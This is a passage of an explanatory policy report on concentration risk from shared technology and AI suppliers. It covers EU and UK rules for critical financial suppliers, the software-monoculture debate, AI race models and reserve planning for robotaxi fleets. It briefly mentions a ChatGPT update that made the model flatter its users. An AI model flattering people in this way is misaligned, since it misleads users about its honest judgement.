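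The source of a mistake affects how much a second provider helps. OpenAI's April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users but did not change Claude, so a business comparing the two could have noticed the difference. A misconception that both models learned from the same text would be much harder to spot. The same may be true of robotaxis, although none of these studies tested cars. The Waymo update that made cars drive past school buses would not have reached another operator's cars, but any company's car might misjudge the depth of a flooded street.

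## How financial regulators treat shared technology suppliers

Finance probably has more developed rules on dependence on shared technology suppliers than any other industry. Many banks rent computing from the same few cloud companies, and when a bank's systems stop, shops, employers and other banks don't get the payments they expect from it. Nikhil Rathi, who heads Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), warned that when the same suppliers serve thousands of firms, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system", according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*.

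A bank cannot solve this problem alone. Suppose one company's cloud is down one day in 1,000 and its rival's is down two. If every bank picks the first because it is more reliable, each has made the safer choice for its own customers, but one day in 1,000 no bank can make payments. A supervisor that collects every bank's contracts can see this concentration, while each bank sees only its own contracts.

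### What a European bank must do

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Its strictest rules on suppliers apply to technology that supports a critical or important function, such as payments.

Suppose a bank runs its payments on Amazon's cloud and wants to move its fraud checks there too. Under the rule in Springlex's *Article 29 Preliminary assessment of ICT concentration risk at entity level*, it must first assess whether the new contract would tie it to a supplier it could not easily replace, and whether it would then have several such contracts with the same supplier or closely connected ones. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, including other suppliers, but it may still choose Amazon.

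The bank also needs an exit strategy for each of these services. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, which reproduces this part of the act, lists the supplier's failure among the risks the strategy must cover. The bank has to identify alternatives, plan how to move its data and services to another supplier or back in-house, and test the plan.

An exit plan helps little in a short outage. Moving a payment system to another cloud can take months, whereas Amazon's outage of October 2025 lasted less than 15 hours. The plan is better suited to a supplier that goes bankrupt or whose service gets steadily worse. The act also requires backups and recovery plans for shorter disruptions, but the bank decides whether these involve a second supplier.

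### Nineteen critical suppliers

The EU's three financial supervisory authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities, can designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that they start with the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep. They then judge each supplier on four criteria:

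- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services
- how important the firms that rely on it are to the financial system
- how far those firms use it for critical or important functions
- how difficult it would be to replace.

A supplier has six weeks to object to being designated critical before the authorities make a final decision, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. The authorities published their first list of critical suppliers on November 18, 2025, and must update it every year.

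| Main business | Suppliers on the first list |
|---|---|
| Cloud computing and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |
| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, FIS, London Stock Exchange Group |

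The list has no company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. It does include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to models. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon therefore has a designated supplier, while one that buys it directly from Anthropic does not. But inspecting Amazon's data centres would reveal little about mistakes in Claude's answers.

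The gap exists partly because the criteria measure existing dependence, and financial firms still seemed to make little use of generative AI for critical functions in 2025. But a popular model could become essential to many banks within months, and supervisors would designate its developer only afterward.

### What the supervisors can enforce

One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each designated supplier. It can demand documents, inspect the supplier's premises and recommend changes, such as removing a single point of failure. If the supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. A company with a turnover of €100 billion a year would pay up to about €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million over six months.

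Suppliers do not face these fines for rejecting a recommendation, but they must give their reasons, and the overseer can make the refusal public. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or stop using the service. That threat is least believable against the suppliers that matter most, because cutting thousands of firms off from Amazon could cause the disruption the act is meant to prevent.

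### Nine designations in Britain

Under a 2023 law, the UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury considers how essential the services are and how many and what kinds of firms rely on them. The regulators recommend candidates, and HM Treasury (2024) expected each decision to take about six months.

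The first four designations took effect on July 13, 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). They covered the British or European businesses of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On November 17 the Treasury added Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 and BlackRock's investment-technology business (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). The law doesn't limit the number of designations, but the government expects it to remain small.

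The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA share oversight of designated suppliers, covering only the services that matter to the whole financial system. These suppliers must assess their own resilience, test how they would cope with severe scenarios and report incidents, according to Thomas, in *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. San Francisco wants robotaxi operators to run similar tests. The UK regulators have not yet settled who will pay for the oversight and are consulting on this until January 19, 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

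Parliament has pressed for faster action on AI. On November 4, 2025, the minister Lucy Rigby told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that she expected the first designation within a year, according to Law360's *UK to designate cloud giants as 'critical third parties' under FSMA 2023* (2025). In January 2026 the committee criticised the regulators for waiting to see how AI developed. It called for stress tests based on AI failures and urged the government to designate critical AI and cloud suppliers. The government has since designated the cloud suppliers, but none of the nine designated companies is mainly an AI developer.

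Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in International Adviser in July that critical suppliers "can introduce new forms of systemic risk" as financial firms come to rely on them. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created after the 2008 crisis to monitor cross-border financial risks. In that role, he wrote to G20 ministers in August 2026 and called the cyber risk from the most advanced AI the "most immediate concern" for the financial system. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, reports that Bailey asked firms and their suppliers to prepare for disruption at many firms at once.

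### The missing data on AI suppliers

The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) summarises some of the best public figures, which come from a 2024 survey of British financial firms. Outside suppliers had implemented 33 percent of the firms' uses of AI, up from 17 percent in 2022. The firms considered about 16 percent of these externally implemented uses highly material, which is only about 5 percent of all their uses of AI.

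The survey also asked firms to name their main suppliers. The top three model suppliers made up 44 percent of those named, up from 18 percent two years earlier. For cloud computing, the top three made up about three-quarters. The model figure counts how often firms named a supplier, so it does not show how much of their work depends on that supplier. The figure is also two years old, and the FSB thinks adoption has since accelerated.

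In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) asked financial authorities how they monitored AI and received 28 responses from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many authorities ask firms whether they use outside AI suppliers, but only a few ask which of those services are critical, and they generally rely on the firms' own judgement. The FSB found little evidence that authorities examine in depth how easily a firm could replace an AI service. Countries also define AI differently, which makes their results hard to combine.

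Surveys of financial firms can easily miss indirect dependence. If two banks buy AI products from different small companies that both rely on the same model, each bank could truthfully name a different supplier. To find the link, a supervisor would have to ask the small companies, but authorities' surveys generally leave out AI suppliers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) suggests counting the critical services that depend on each supplier or on closely connected ones, and estimating how long switching would take and how much it would cost.

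The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation from June, warns that a supplier may change the model behind its product without giving banks enough notice. A bank could then be relying on a model it has not tested. The FSB also warns that firms using the same models may react alike in a crisis. For example, if their models all recommend selling the same bonds, prices could fall further, even though every system is working.

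For important uses of AI, the FSB proposes voluntary exit strategies that might include switching to another supplier or doing the work by hand. The manual option could fail as dependence grows. The same document describes an insurer whose AI drafts a preliminary assessment in about 45 seconds, down from one to three days. To take that work back, the insurer would need to keep enough trained staff to handle about 4,000 requests a month.

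### Why regulators do not require a second supplier

Neither the EU nor Britain requires a bank to use more than one cloud or AI supplier. Banks and cloud companies have practical reasons to oppose such a rule. To run a payment system on two clouds, a bank must keep two sets of data synchronized, train staff on both clouds and test every change twice. It may also have to give up features that only one cloud offers. The Financial Stability Board cautions that relying on too many suppliers can make a firm's systems complex and hard to manage, and that large suppliers can improve security.

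Supporters of requiring a second supplier can point to Form3, one of the suppliers Britain designated in November. It runs its payment technology on several clouds at once, so the arrangement is possible, at least for a company that designs its systems that way. Supporters can also argue that a bank comparing costs counts mainly its own losses, although an outage also harms people waiting for its payments. This is a good reason for regulators to intervene, but the case for requiring a second supplier also depends on whether that supplier would keep working when the first failed.

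The current rules could even increase concentration, according to some experts in WatersTechnology's *Dora technical standards shoot for break in the clouds*. One plausible reason is that a small supplier may struggle to afford the audits and meet the contract terms that banks must now demand, while Amazon or Microsoft can spread the cost over thousands of customers. A bank might also treat a supplier's place on the list of critical suppliers as an endorsement.

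### Did the rules change any outage?

Most of the large outages of 2024 to 2026 provide little evidence of how well oversight works, because the supplier involved was not yet subject to it.

| Outage | Position of the supplier at the time |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Neither the EU's nor Britain's rules applied yet |
| Amazon, October 2025 | The EU designated it a month later and Britain nine months later |
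| Cloudflare, November 18, 2025 | Absent from the EU's first list, which came out the same day |
| Claude, September 2026 | Neither the EU's first list nor Britain's included Anthropic |
| Google's London data centre, October 2026 | Designated by both |
| Microsoft's email, November 2026 | Designated by both |

Designation did not prevent the last two incidents. The London fault disrupted HSBC and Lloyds even though both banks were subject to rules on planning for disruption, but British oversight of Google was only three months old at the time. Microsoft had installed its faulty update in July, the month British oversight of the company began, and supervisors could hardly have found a defect that Microsoft's own tests had missed. British oversight of Microsoft may not cover email.

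A fairer test would compare banks hit by the same outage. If banks that had rehearsed losing Google's London zone recovered in one hour and banks that hadn't took six, the rehearsals probably helped. Supervisors can ask banks for their test records and recovery times, so they could make this comparison without waiting for another outage.

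## Would requiring diversity reduce the risk?

A *diversity requirement* is a rule that makes a service use several providers or designs. Financial regulators have so far left that choice to the banks, but security experts called for such rules as early as 2003, when nearly every office computer ran Microsoft Windows. Splitting a service among several providers makes it less likely that everything stops at once, but more likely that some part of it is down at any given time. The rule makes society safer only if the total outages it prevents would do more harm than the partial outages it adds.

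### The argument over Windows

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a paper by seven security experts, argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a danger to society. The main danger it described was worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. A worm spreads fastest when its next target is predictable, and nearly all targets had the same flaws. The paper called the resulting chain of infections a cascade failure.

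A spare server helps when the first one breaks down, but a worm that can infect the first can also infect an identical spare, so the spare needs a different design to protect against it. Patches were not enough to stop the Slammer worm, which spread through a flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier.

Geer and colleagues wanted governments to stop any operating system from running on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government. They also wanted Microsoft to publish how its programs exchange data, so that customers could switch to competitors more easily. They saw little value in breaking Microsoft into one company for Windows and another for its applications, because that would create two monopolies and leave everyone running the same software. Splitting a robotaxi company in two would also achieve little if both halves kept the same driving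 system.

The trade association that published the report had warned about Microsoft's dominance during the company's 1990s antitrust case, but it said the experts had reached their conclusions independently.

Dave Aucsmith argued in the printed debate *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003) that diversity costs money. Companies use one kind of computer because it is cheaper to buy and maintain, and with several kinds they would have to write their own programs several times. He pointed out that an airline does not fly as many types of aircraft as it can, even though doing so would reduce the chance that a design defect grounds its whole fleet. This is a good argument for letting each airline choose its own aircraft. But if every airline in a country flew the same aircraft, one defect could ground them all, and no single airline would have much reason to prevent that.

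One of the seven experts, Bruce Schneier, later came to doubt part of the argument. In 2006 he still thought the danger had grown, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*. Four years later Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, described three flaws in the case he had helped to make:

- Computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. The Storm worm reached at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims.
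- Experts can secure one system better than less skilled staff can secure two.
- Two systems provide very little variety compared with hundreds of kinds of potato, and an attacker who needs only one way into a network now has two systems to try.

He still considered monoculture dangerous but thought it more important to protect the systems people already had. His first objection is much weaker for AI fleets. Office computers differ because thousands of people set them up, whereas a robotaxi operator sends the same software to every car. When Waymo recalled its cars, it estimated that all of them had the defect.

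In 2007, a workshop for the US Air Force considered its plan to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. The workshop's report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Fred Schneider and Ken Birman, 2008), advised the Air Force to go ahead. Many attacks exploit mistakes in how someone has set up a machine, and experts can check one standard configuration very carefully. Uniform software is more vulnerable to attacks on flaws in the software itself, so for those the report recommended *artificial diversity*, in which each computer automatically rearranges its programs in memory so that an attack that works on one copy fails on the next.

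Artificial diversity costs much less than a second supplier, but the attacks it blocks often still crash the program. That is a good trade for an office computer that holds secrets but a worse one for robotaxis, because an attack that crashed every car's driving program would stop the fleet.

### Four operators instead of one

Suppose one operator runs a whole service and is down 0.1 percent of the time, or almost nine hours a year. A regulator then splits the service equally among four operators, each down just as often. If their failures are independent, the probability that all four are down at once is 0.001⁴, or one in a trillion. The probability that at least one is down is 1 − 0.999⁴, or about 0.4 percent.

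Now suppose that a tenth of each operator's downtime comes from something all four share, such as a cloud provider. All four are then down at once in at least 0.01 percent of hours.

| | One operator | Four independent operators | Four operators with a shared dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the service that is down | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Hours in which everything is down | 0.1% (8.8 hours a year) | 1 in a trillion | 0.01% (53 minutes a year) |
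| Hours in which something is down | 0.1% | 0.4% (35 hours a year) | 0.37% (32 hours a year) |
| Harm, if it grows with the square of the share that is down | 100 | 25 | 33 |

The shared dependency reduces the gain from about a billionfold to tenfold, which is still large, but adding operators cannot increase it. Even with 100 operators, everything would still stop for 53 minutes a year. Moving half of them to another cloud could remove nearly all of that downtime. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) derives a similar limit for AI systems that monitor for trouble, where adding more systems that are all alike cannot remove the error they share.

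The example also assumes that small operators are as reliable as a large one, which is doubtful. Suppose it costs $400 million a year to keep a driving system safe and up to date, whatever the size of the fleet. One operator with 20,000 cars would pay $20,000 per car, while four operators with 5,000 cars each would pay $80,000 per car. The smaller operators may be tempted to spend less on safety.

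If harm grows with the square of the share of the fleet that is down, four independent operators do less harm than one as long as each is down less than about four times as often as the single operator would be. Injuries simply add up, so even a slightly higher crash rate with four operators would mean more injuries than with one.

### When one failure is enough

For some dangers, the third row of the table matters more than the second. If one company's AI model helps someone make a deadly virus, refusals by three other companies' models don't prevent the harm. If each developer independently has a 1 percent chance of releasing a model that leads to a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of four developers does so is about 3.9 percent.

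This assumes that each of the four developers is as dangerous as one developer alone would be. If four companies together trained only as many models as one would have, and were just as careful, the risk would stay about the same. But competing companies usually train their own most powerful models, and competition may also make them less careful.

A single model can pose risks from both outages and misuse. If hospitals all rely on it, adding a second provider would make them safer during an outage, but it would also give criminals another model they could misuse.

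### A race to build the first powerful AI

The idea that competition makes developers less careful has a well-known mathematical form in a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It assumes that the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything:

- Each of *n* teams has a random level of skill between 0 and µ. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
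- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.
- If a rival's AI works, a losing team gets 1 − *e*. The *enmity*, *e*, is 0 if teams do not care who wins and 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster.

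Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

*s* = µ/(*en*)

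or 1, if that is smaller. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*. With µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams take every precaution, but with four teams the probability of disaster is 50 percent. Each of the four is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

The model's formulas for all three states of knowledge give these probabilities of disaster when *e* is 0.5:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
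|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case, only unskilled teams cut corners, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be unskilled.

Several of the model's assumptions are disputable. An article in Lawfare argues that competition in AI has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy what the leader learns, and that few AI products become harder to leave as more people use them. If so, finishing first is worth less than the model assumes, and teams have less reason to take risks for it. But the article also says that thinking of AI as a race rewards speed over caution, so companies might still cut corners for a prize that does not exist.

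In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. By contrast, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that every lab's research adds to a shared danger. Each lab bears only part of the danger it creates but improves its own odds of winning by going faster. In Gan's main example, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. These figures are not forecasts. Gan's model was fitted to the 75 percent figure, which came from a published scenario, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact numbers.

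Gan's results also suggest that the number of labs matters less than whether a rule limits their speed. If three labs all followed the pace that was best for them jointly, the probability would fall from 75 to 6 percent. If only one lab did, it would fall to 57 percent. Labs would also slow down if they all published every finding immediately, since none could get ahead. However, real companies publish late or not at all.

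*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of firms by a different argument. When more firms divide the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good, because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them anyway. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes policies these findings might favour, including fewer firms with more resources each and a cautious public project.

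*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence from human players. Their choices depended on their rival's behaviour and their position in the race, and those who fell behind took more risks. A rule that kept weak competitors in business might therefore preserve the companies most tempted to take risks with safety. But the races were short, and the researchers found these patterns by exploring the data rather than testing a prediction made beforehand.

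These arguments concern companies that develop the most powerful models, so they have little bearing on robotaxi operators. A rule can also spread the use of AI without adding developers, for example by requiring a hospital to keep accounts with two existing providers. Such a rule could still help a third or fourth developer survive by giving it customers.

A cap on market share could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. It might attract another lab, which raises the risk in Gan's example, but it would also make winning less valuable, which lowers it. If the prize for commercial leadership were a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, the probability of catastrophe with three labs would fall from 75 to 49 percent. Gan does not model a cap, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

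### Planning to lose the largest unit

Electricity grids offer an alternative to requiring a certain number of suppliers. NERC's *BAL-002-3*, a reliability standard for the North American grid, makes operators identify their "most severe single contingency", the largest loss of power that one failure could cause, and prepare to have at least that much power in reserve. If the largest possible loss is a 1,200-megawatt power station, the grid may keep the station, but its operators must prepare to have at least 1,200 megawatts in reserve.

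The reserve also has to work quickly. An order from FERC, the federal energy regulator, refers to a 15-minute period for rebalancing supply and demand. In western North America, WECC sets a second minimum of 3 percent of demand plus 3 percent of generation, and operators must meet the larger of the two minimums. With demand and generation both at 30,000 megawatts, the required reserve would be 1,800 megawatts, even if the largest power station produced only 1,200.

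The rule does not cover the loss of several large units at once. NERC's *BAL-002-2 Background Document* (2015) states that such events, "although unlikely, do occur". On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost all their power in about 90 seconds, and Spain needed 16 hours to restore it, according to Digital Substation. Investigators blamed several factors, above all a failure to control excessive voltage (reported by Euronews, 2026). A reserve meant to replace lost generation does not by itself fix high voltage. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, called the blackout the first of its kind, so past failures would have been a poor guide to how much protection the grid needed.

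Here is how the rule might apply to a city whose taxis are mostly one fleet. All the numbers are assumptions:

- In a busy hour, passengers take 10,000 taxi trips. One robotaxi fleet carries 6,000, a second fleet 2,000 and human drivers 2,000.
- When a fleet stops, the others can carry 20 percent more than usual.
- A standby driver can carry two passengers an hour and costs $30 an hour.

If the largest fleet stops, the others can take 800 of its 6,000 trips. The city would need 2,600 standby drivers for the remaining 5,200, at a cost of $78,000 an hour, or $7.80 for every taxi trip in the city. Few cities would pay that. If only 15 percent of the fleet's trips are urgent, such as journeys to hospital, and the city replaces only those, it has to cover 900 trips. If the other drivers and cars put those passengers first, 50 standby drivers can take the rest, at a cost of 15 cents per taxi trip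 in the city.

If both robotaxi fleets depend on the same data centre, one failure can stop 8,000 trips, of which 1,200 are urgent. Human drivers can take only 400 extra trips, so the city needs 400 standby drivers instead of 50. A regulator therefore has to plan for the largest group of systems that can fail together, which may be bigger than the largest company's fleet.

The city could also limit how large a fleet may grow. If the other fleets can carry a fraction *k* more trips than usual, they can fully replace a stopped fleet only if its share of trips is no more than *k*/(1 + *k*). When *k* is 0.2, that limit is about 17 percent, so the city would need at least six fleets. Geer and colleagues' limit of one half would be far too high here, because the city would still lose 40 percent of its trips if a fleet of that size stopped.

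Taxi passengers can wait or take a bus, which makes the problem easier than running a grid. In other ways it is harder, because stopped robotaxis can block the roads that standby drivers need, while a power station that shuts down doesn't obstruct the others.

### Rules and their gaps

Each of these rules deals with only some of the ways in which fleets fail together.

| Rule | Helps most against | Main cost | Does not cover |
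|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on market share | One operator's fault or suspension | Lost economies of scale and perhaps weaker safety | A model, cloud or network that several operators share |
| Second provider for essential services | An outage at one provider or an order against it | Extra testing and idle capacity | Mistakes that both providers make |
| Disclosure of shared dependencies | Backups that would fail with the main system | Reporting, and information that could help attackers | Anything, unless someone acts on it |
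| Ability to run without a network | Lost connections and cloud outages | More equipment in each unit and less supervision while offline | Faults in the unit's own software |
| Reserve staff and human-operated capacity | Backlogs, and long stoppages of a fleet | Wages for people who are mostly idle | Stoppages that also block roads or telephone lines |
| Enforced staged rollout | Faulty updates that show themselves quickly | Slower repairs, including security fixes | Defects that stay hidden for months |

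A cap on market share, such as the 5 percent limit that a ride-hailing driver proposed for self-driving cars in California, is the bluntest way to require diversity. It applies even to an operator with an excellent safety record, and if regulators count brands instead of driving systems, it still allows many brands to use the same system.

Requiring a second provider only for essential services is more precise, because the rule would cover a hospital's appointment system but not a photo app. The economies-of-scale objection still applies. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that organisations usually build all their agents on one model because using different models takes extra work and makes the agents harder to maintain and predict.

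Standardising on one tool can cause its own problems, though they are hard to prove. In March 2026, after Amazon had told most of its engineers to use its coding agent Kiro, its online shop failed several times in a few days. Internal documents linked the failures to changes made with AI, but Amazon disputed the link. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites the case in arguing that societies are resilient because their many institutions fail for unrelated reasons. But Amazon had also cut many corporate jobs, which might explain the failures equally well, and nobody has shown that a mixture of coding tools would have prevented them.

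A more basic objection is that a second provider may not be different enough. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies AI agents in financial markets and finds that misleading information makes them err together. It concludes that using more models from more providers does not address the main cause of this, and suggests that regulators audit how much models' errors overlap. This is further evidence that a second provider is a poor check on mistakes, but it does not weaken the case for keeping one as a backup for outages.

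*The Oracle's Fingerprint* similarly proposes that regulators could require organisations to disclose their use of AI in important forecasts, or to assess diversity when several of them use AI to judge the same risk. Such audits cost much less than maintaining a second system and could show where one would be worth having.

A city would also need disclosure of shared dependencies to apply the grid's rule. Customers of Anthropic and Grok could not have learned from a public list of providers that both services depended on machines SpaceX operated. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls dependence on a few cloud and model providers a single point of failure, and *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues for bringing AI providers under the rules that already require British financial firms to prepare for disruption. A full map of dependencies would show attackers where to strike, so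 supervisors might keep the details confidential and publish only how much of each service could fail together.

China's new standard already deals with robotaxis that lose their connection. Other services could keep a smaller model on site so they can run without a network. A clinic might use one to look up drug interactions during an outage, although it would have to keep the model up to date and make sure staff knew its limits.

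A staged rollout creates temporary diversity, because part of the fleet runs the new version while the rest runs the old one. It needs no second company, so it loses no economies of scale and adds no competitor to the AI race. The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages show that a rule requiring staged rollouts would have to cover configuration and data files as well as programs. The rule would also need an exception for urgent security fixes, which operators might use for other updates unless they had to report each use.

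San Francisco's request for emergency plans and rehearsals comes closest to a rule on reserve capacity for robotaxis. SFMTA also wants operators to update the plans whenever they expand their fleets or service areas, and to hold rehearsals on the road if the city asks. The city's emergency dispatchers have had long waits on Waymo's hotline, so such a rule should test how quickly someone answers during a surge, as well as counting staff. SFMTA also observed that companies cooperate best with local officials while a permit decision is pending. Regulators could use this by approving expansions in steps, each conditional on a successful rehearsal with the larger fleet.
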